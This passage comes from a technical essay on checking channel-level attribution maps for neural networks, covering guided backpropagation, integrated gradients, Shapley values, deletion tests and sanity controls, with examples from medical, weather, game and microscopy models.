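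It is also somewhat unclear which rule the team applied. Their text describes guided backpropagation correctly, but their formula puts the second condition on the ReLU's own derivative instead of on the backward signal, which would give the plain gradient. This may only be a notation error.

Even the better methods sometimes failed on individual recordings. In one case, the map ranked electrode CP3 as the most important for the predicted class, but removing it raised the probability of that class from 0.60 to 0.98.

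### When the test misleads

A deletion test can mislead even when it includes a comparison with random maps. In the experiments by Ismail and colleagues, the methods whose top-ranked entries caused the steepest loss of accuracy when deleted often had the lowest precision and recall. Two studies from 2026 show other ways such tests can mislead.

Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two networks to recognise heartbeats that indicate a risk of a dangerous rhythm. One received each heartbeat as an ordinary black trace, and the other received the same trace with a coloured area beneath part of it. The team altered the regions that each map marked and measured how far the predicted risk fell, which they called faithfulness. On 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people, the median faithfulness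 of guided backpropagation was 0.62 with colour and −0.12 without.

Most of that difference came from the predictions. Within the colour network, the median faithfulness of guided backpropagation was 0.698 on the heartbeats that the network flagged and −0.092 on those it missed. Across the methods, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted risk, probably because a risk that is already near zero can barely fall, however good the map is. The colour network flagged 85 of the 125 heartbeats, while the other network flagged only 23. On the 20 that both flagged, the advantage in faithfulness disappeared.

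When someone tests a map of a game position by removing channels, the result may also depend on the move's original probability. If the program gives a move a probability of 2%, removing the right channel can lower it by at most two percentage points, so the map may look worse than one for a move with a probability of 90%. Using the logit avoids this limit, but the size of the change may still vary with the prediction.

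The value that replaces the erased input also matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods, but not guided backpropagation, on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They erased patches in order of importance and measured the area under the network's confidence curve, where a smaller area means a better map. The table gives some of their results.

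| How the patches were erased | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a value far below any in the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Replaced with the lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Hidden from the network's attention layers | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With the extreme value, Grad-CAM barely beats a random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the network cannot attend to the patches, both are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think the extreme value produces images so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapses whichever patches are replaced. The best-performing method also depends on the replacement.

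Jin and colleagues replaced whole MRI sequences with zeros to compute the Shapley values. Another baseline, such as the same sequence from a different patient, could have changed the reference order and therefore guided backpropagation's score of 0.80. In a stack of game input channels, zero can be an ordinary value in one channel and an impossible one in another, so using the same baseline for every channel would not test them equally.

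## A procedure for producing and checking a channel-level explanation

The errors described so far are rarely visible in a heatmap, so a user has to look for them deliberately. A guided backpropagation map takes little compute, so most of the work is running the controls and removing channels.

### Before computing a map

Start by writing the question as a sentence that names one output of the model. For a mahjong program, it could be one of these:

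- Would the logit for discarding the five of bamboo rise if this input rose slightly? This asks about sensitivity, and the gradient answers it.
- How much of that logit comes from the look-ahead channels? This asks about contribution, so it needs a baseline.
- Would the program still discard the five of bamboo without the look-ahead channels? This asks about reliance, so the user has to remove those channels and run the model again.

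If the user wants to compare two discards, the output to explain is the difference between their logits. Choosing the output first keeps the user from computing the easiest map and then finding a question to fit it.

The analyst next chooses a meaningful change for each channel, such as one tile or 8,000 points, and multiplies the channel's entries by it. The analyst also groups one-hot categories, history planes and other overlapping channels, and decides how to total the entries in each group and in each broadcast plane. The analyst makes these choices before looking at a map, because different totals can put different channels first.

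Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting how an explanation was produced and checked, though they do not present it as an agreed standard. It covers the output being explained, how features are grouped, the baseline, the computing budget, the results of sanity checks, and whether the displayed values are signed, absolute, clipped or smoothed.

### Computing two maps and comparing signs

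This check computes the gradient map and the guided map for the same output and counts the entries where their signs differ. In the three-channel network, x₁ has opposite signs in the two maps, and x₃ is zero only in the guided map. The check counts these two kinds of error separately, because an opposite sign gives the wrong direction and a false zero hides an effect. It excludes entries whose gradient is close to zero, where rounding can decide the sign.

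If a channel has opposite signs in the guided and gradient maps, the guided map is not evidence that raising the channel supports the answer. If about half of all the nonzero guided entries have the wrong sign, their signs predict the effects of small changes no better than chance. In a deep network with weights of both signs, identical maps probably mean that the library did not apply the guided rule to the ReLUs and returned the gradient twice.

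### Controls

Run the controls on many inputs, since a single position can pass or fail by luck.

The first control replaces the trained weights with several different sets of random weights and compares how the trained and randomized networks rank the channels by their totals. If the rankings nearly match, the map should be discarded, because its ranking comes from the input and the network's layout rather than from training. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, ran this control on Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, for three forecasts and five sets of random weights. The strength of the gradient maps fell to less than a thousandth of its original value on average. The control should compare rankings as well as the size of the values, because a guided map could shrink just as much and still rank the channels in the same order.

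The second control is to compute the map for a rival class. If the guided map ranks the channels similarly for both classes while the gradient ranks them differently, the guided map is unsuitable for explaining why the model preferred one class.

The third control adds a noise channel, which usually requires training another copy of the model. A good noise channel resembles the real ones. One way to make it is to fill it, for each example, with a real channel's values from another, randomly chosen example. It then has the same range and number of zeros as the real channel but no connection to the answer. If the noise channel ranks above channels that the user planned to report, the map does not support reporting them. With hundreds of real channels, several noise channels are better than one because they show how high a useless channel can rank by chance.

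The fourth control needs no training. It multiplies one input channel by 10 and divides that channel's first-layer weights by 10, which leaves the model's function unchanged. The chosen change for that channel is now ten times larger in the new units, so the converted results should be the same as before. If the ranking changes by more than rounding error, the conversion contains a mistake, and comparisons between channels are unreliable until it is fixed.

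The fifth control is to add a channel that decides the label. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text models, in which researchers insert words that give away the label, check that the trained model uses them, and see whether the explanation ranks them near the top. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) takes a related approach, using an artificial dataset with a known correct attribution for every sample. The paper warns that judging maps by eye can lead people to pick favourable examples.

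To test guided backpropagation, we plant the channel differently in two copies of the model. In the first, the channel is 1 when the chosen class is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, the values are swapped, so a 0 supports the class. The guided rule may keep the first channel and lose the second because it discards negative signals. Before judging the maps, we shuffle the planted channel between examples and check that accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the model may not be using the channel.

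If the map does not put the first planted channel near the top, it is unreliable for this kind of model. If it misses only the second, a high rank may still be informative, but a low rank provides little information. Passing both tests is limited evidence, because a planted channel is simpler than most real ones and the copy is a different network.

An explanation that names positions also needs a stability check. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, added noise to one input channel of a regional weather model with 21 channels. In their example, the prediction changed by only about 1%, but the areas marked by the gradient moved to nearby places. If such noise moves the marked area away from a place the explanation names, the explanation should omit that place. This check suits continuous channels, because the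 values in a binary plane can't change slightly and remain legal.

### Removing channels

None of the controls shows that the model relied on a channel for a particular answer. Testing that requires removing the leading channels and measuring how the output changes. The test should also include some low-ranked channels, because a guided map can miss an important one, as it does with x₃ in the three-channel network. If removing the leading channels changes the output no more than removing randomly chosen ones of the same type, the map has not identified what the model relied on.

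Each choice of replacement distorts the result in its own way:

| Replacement | What it distorts |
|---|---|
| Zero | It is an impossible value in some channels. A channel that is already zero shows no effect. |
| The channel's mean | In a chess plane, it puts a small fraction of a piece on many squares. |
| Values from another example | The channel looks realistic alone but may contradict the others, for instance by putting two pieces on one square. |
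| Values chosen to fit the remaining channels | It needs a second model to generate them. If a copy of the channel remains, the second model can restore what the user removed. |

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares many such replacements and argues for the last kind. It also distinguishes drawing values for the removed features together from drawing each one separately. Drawing values for a group of channels together means taking them all from a single other example, so that they stay consistent with one another.

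The result can depend on what replaces the channel. If x₃ averages 2 over the data, replacing it with its mean changes nothing, but replacing it with zero lowers the logit. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution is ill-defined without a stated baseline, even for a very simple model, and that geoscience applications seem to have overlooked this. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence a fault only if the user hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. A sensible minimum is to try two replacements and report both results. If a channel matters under only one of them, the claim should name that replacement.

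Removing each of the 1,012 channels of Mortal v4 in turn takes 1,012 forward passes for one position, plus one for the unchanged input. If a pass takes a millisecond, that is about a second, so a user does not need a guided map to decide which single channels to test. Testing pairs matters when channels are redundant, but removing every pair takes 511,566 passes, or about eight and a half minutes. Grouping the channels by meaning takes fewer passes, since 20 groups form only 190 pairs.

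### Reliance over a whole dataset

Removing channels from one input explains one answer, while shuffling a channel between the test examples and measuring the loss of accuracy shows how much the model relies on that channel in general. *Perceptual Score* (2021) turned this into a measure for models that combine several kinds of data. If A is the normal accuracy and B is the accuracy after shuffling, one version of the score is (A − B)/A, so a fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.69 gives a score of 0.25.

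*Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023) uses this score on two kinds of network trained to recognise types of aircraft in satellite images with red, green, blue and near-infrared channels. One stacks all four channels at the input, and the other processes the near-infrared channel in a separate branch and joins the branches just before classification. All the models trained for this task had accuracies between 91.8% and 92.5%, but the stacked network relied more on the colour channels, while the two-branch network relied more on near-infrared.

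Two models with similar accuracy may therefore use different channels, so a user has to repeat the checks for every new network design. When Godfrey and colleagues trained networks to label the parts of city images instead, both designs relied more on colour, especially the one with two branches. They trained only one network of each design for that task, so chance may explain the difference between the designs.

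Shuffling can also hide an effect. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes push the score in opposite directions and can cancel out. It recommends measuring them separately.

### Dividing the output among channels

To divide the change in the output among the channels, integrated gradients multiplies each entry's change from the baseline by its average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

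In the three-channel network, the input is (1, 0, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The logit is −1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so there is a change of 1 to divide. A point on the path is (α, 0, 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1:

- z₁ = α, so h₁ is active.
- z₂ = 2α − 2α + 1 = 1, so h₂ is active.
- z₃ = −2α, so h₃ is inactive.

The same units are active along the whole path after the starting point, so the gradient stays at (−1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by the change in each entry gives

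(−1 · 1, 1 · 0, 1 · 2) = (−1, 0, 2)

These values add up to 1, as they should. In most networks, units switch on or off along the path, and the user has to average the gradient over many points. The total should still match the change in the output. If it does not, the user needs more points. A matching total shows that the averaging is accurate but not that the baseline makes sense.

Shapley values divide the same change by averaging over the orders in which the channels can join the baseline. Here x₂ already equals its baseline, so only the order of x₁ and x₃ matters:

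- Adding x₁ first takes the logit from −1 to −2, and adding x₃ then takes it to 0. In this order, x₁ adds −1 and x₃ adds 2.
- Adding x₃ first takes the logit from −1 to 0, and adding x₁ then leaves it there. In this order, x₃ adds 1 and x₁ adds 0.

The averages are −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₃.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient map | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
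| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit after removal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient's total of 1 is a coincidence. Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ because integrated gradients changes the channels together along a path, while the Shapley method switches them on one at a time. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that they explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

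Exact Shapley values for Mortal v4's individual channels would take 2^1012 forward passes. Grouping the channels reduces this to 4,096 passes for 12 groups or just over a million for 20. With more groups, a user can sample random orders and report the remaining uncertainty. Groups also make redundant channels easier to interpret. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), with u = v = 1 and a zero baseline, each channel has a Shapley value of 0.5 but a removal effect of zero. If the two channels form one group, the group's Shapley value and removal effect are both 1.

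Integrated gradients requires one forward and one backward pass for each point on the path, regardless of the number of channels. With fifty points, it takes about fifty times as long as computing a guided backpropagation map.

### Integrated gradients in weather models

Researchers working with many weather variables have often chosen integrated gradients. Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues used it in *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) on MetNet-2, a Google model that forecasts rain from inputs including radar, satellite images and 612 variables describing the state of the atmosphere. They set every variable to its minimum for the baseline, because the model then predicts almost no chance of rain. They combined the results over space, forecasts and samples to get one value per variable.

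This baseline makes sense for the output but less so for some inputs. The minimum of a wind component is the strongest wind in one direction, not calm air. Essafouri and colleagues note that the inputs along the path may also have no physical meaning. *RainPro-8* (2025), a later rainfall model, still uses the minimum of each variable. *Global Extreme Heat Forecasting Using Neural Weather Models* (2022) instead searches between the minimum and maximum values for the input whose forecast is closest to the normal climate, and uses that as the baseline.

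Espeholt and colleagues found that absolute vorticity, a measure of the air's rotation, became more important at high altitude as the forecast reached further ahead, which fits meteorological theory. They also ranked the 612 variables and tested the model with only the top 260, 150 or 100. Leaving out the lower-ranked variables made the forecasts worse, especially at later hours, so those variables also carried useful information. They did not test randomly chosen sets of the same sizes, so the experiment does not show how good the ranking was.

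Removal tests give some support for the method. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) erased the inputs that each attribution method ranked highest, measured how much a radar-based rain forecast worsened, and found that integrated gradients did best.

GeoXplain keeps more detail by making a separate map for each weather variable at each height. Its baseline is a smoothed copy of the input, so integrated gradients measures how much local departures from the surrounding weather contribute to the forecast. A variable whose value is uniformly high over a wide region would receive almost no attribution. In nine test cases, the total attribution differed from the change in the forecast by 0.02% to 3%.

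GeoXplain offers RISE as a cross-check, a method that hides random areas of one variable and records how the forecast changes. For a humidity forecast over Zurich, Koprolin and colleagues found that RISE marked regions similar to those from integrated gradients. But RISE fills the hidden areas from the same smoothed baseline as integrated gradients, so the agreement does not test the choice of baseline. RISE also hides each area at all heights at once, so it cannot confirm which height mattered. Even with 1,024 random masks, maps from two independent sets of masks had an average correlation of only 0.68.

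### Learned channel weights in microscopy

Another approach builds the channel ranking into the model. *Learning Channel Importance for High Content Imaging* (Siegismund, Wieser and colleagues, 2023) does this for microscope images in which each channel shows a different stained part of the cell. The model's first layer, DCMIX, multiplies each channel by a learned non-negative weight and adds the results into one image. The rest of the network receives only this image, and the weights serve as the ranking.

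The first test of DCMIX used handwritten digits with two added noise channels. The digit channel received a weight of 0.82, and the noise channels received 0.21 and 0.22. The ranking was correct, but a useless channel can evidently receive about a quarter of the weight of an informative one.

They then used cell images with six channels, for which earlier researchers had computed Shapley values. Their ranking of the channels had a correlation of 0.89 with the Shapley ranking. A random order of six channels would reach that correlation about once in 60 tries. Another method, LassoNet, gave the top rank to the channel that should have contained no important information.

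DCMIX gives one ranking for the whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single image. It also requires a new model, and so do the trained masks that Hammersborg and Strümke used in chess. DCMIX adds the channels into one image, which suits stains of the same cell better than game planes. A chess network would have to distinguish a knight from a castling right by brightness, and the mixing layer could not subtract a suppressor channel because it has no negative weights.

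### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table gives the least evidence for each claim, assuming that the map or model has passed the relevant controls.

| Claim | Least evidence | Can a guided map supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| This input feeds active units that support the answer | A positive guided entry and a check that the rule acted at every ReLU | Yes |
| Raising this input slightly would raise the logit | The gradient | No |
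| This channel accounts for a certain share of the logit | Integrated gradients or Shapley values with a stated baseline | No |
| The model relied on this channel for this answer | Removal, alone and with overlapping channels, using at least two replacements | No, but it can suggest what to remove |
| This channel made the model prefer one move to another | Removal, measured on the difference between the two logits | No |
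| The model relies on this channel in general | Shuffling the channel across a test set | No |
| The model ignores this channel | No effect from removal, alone or in groups, on many inputs | No |
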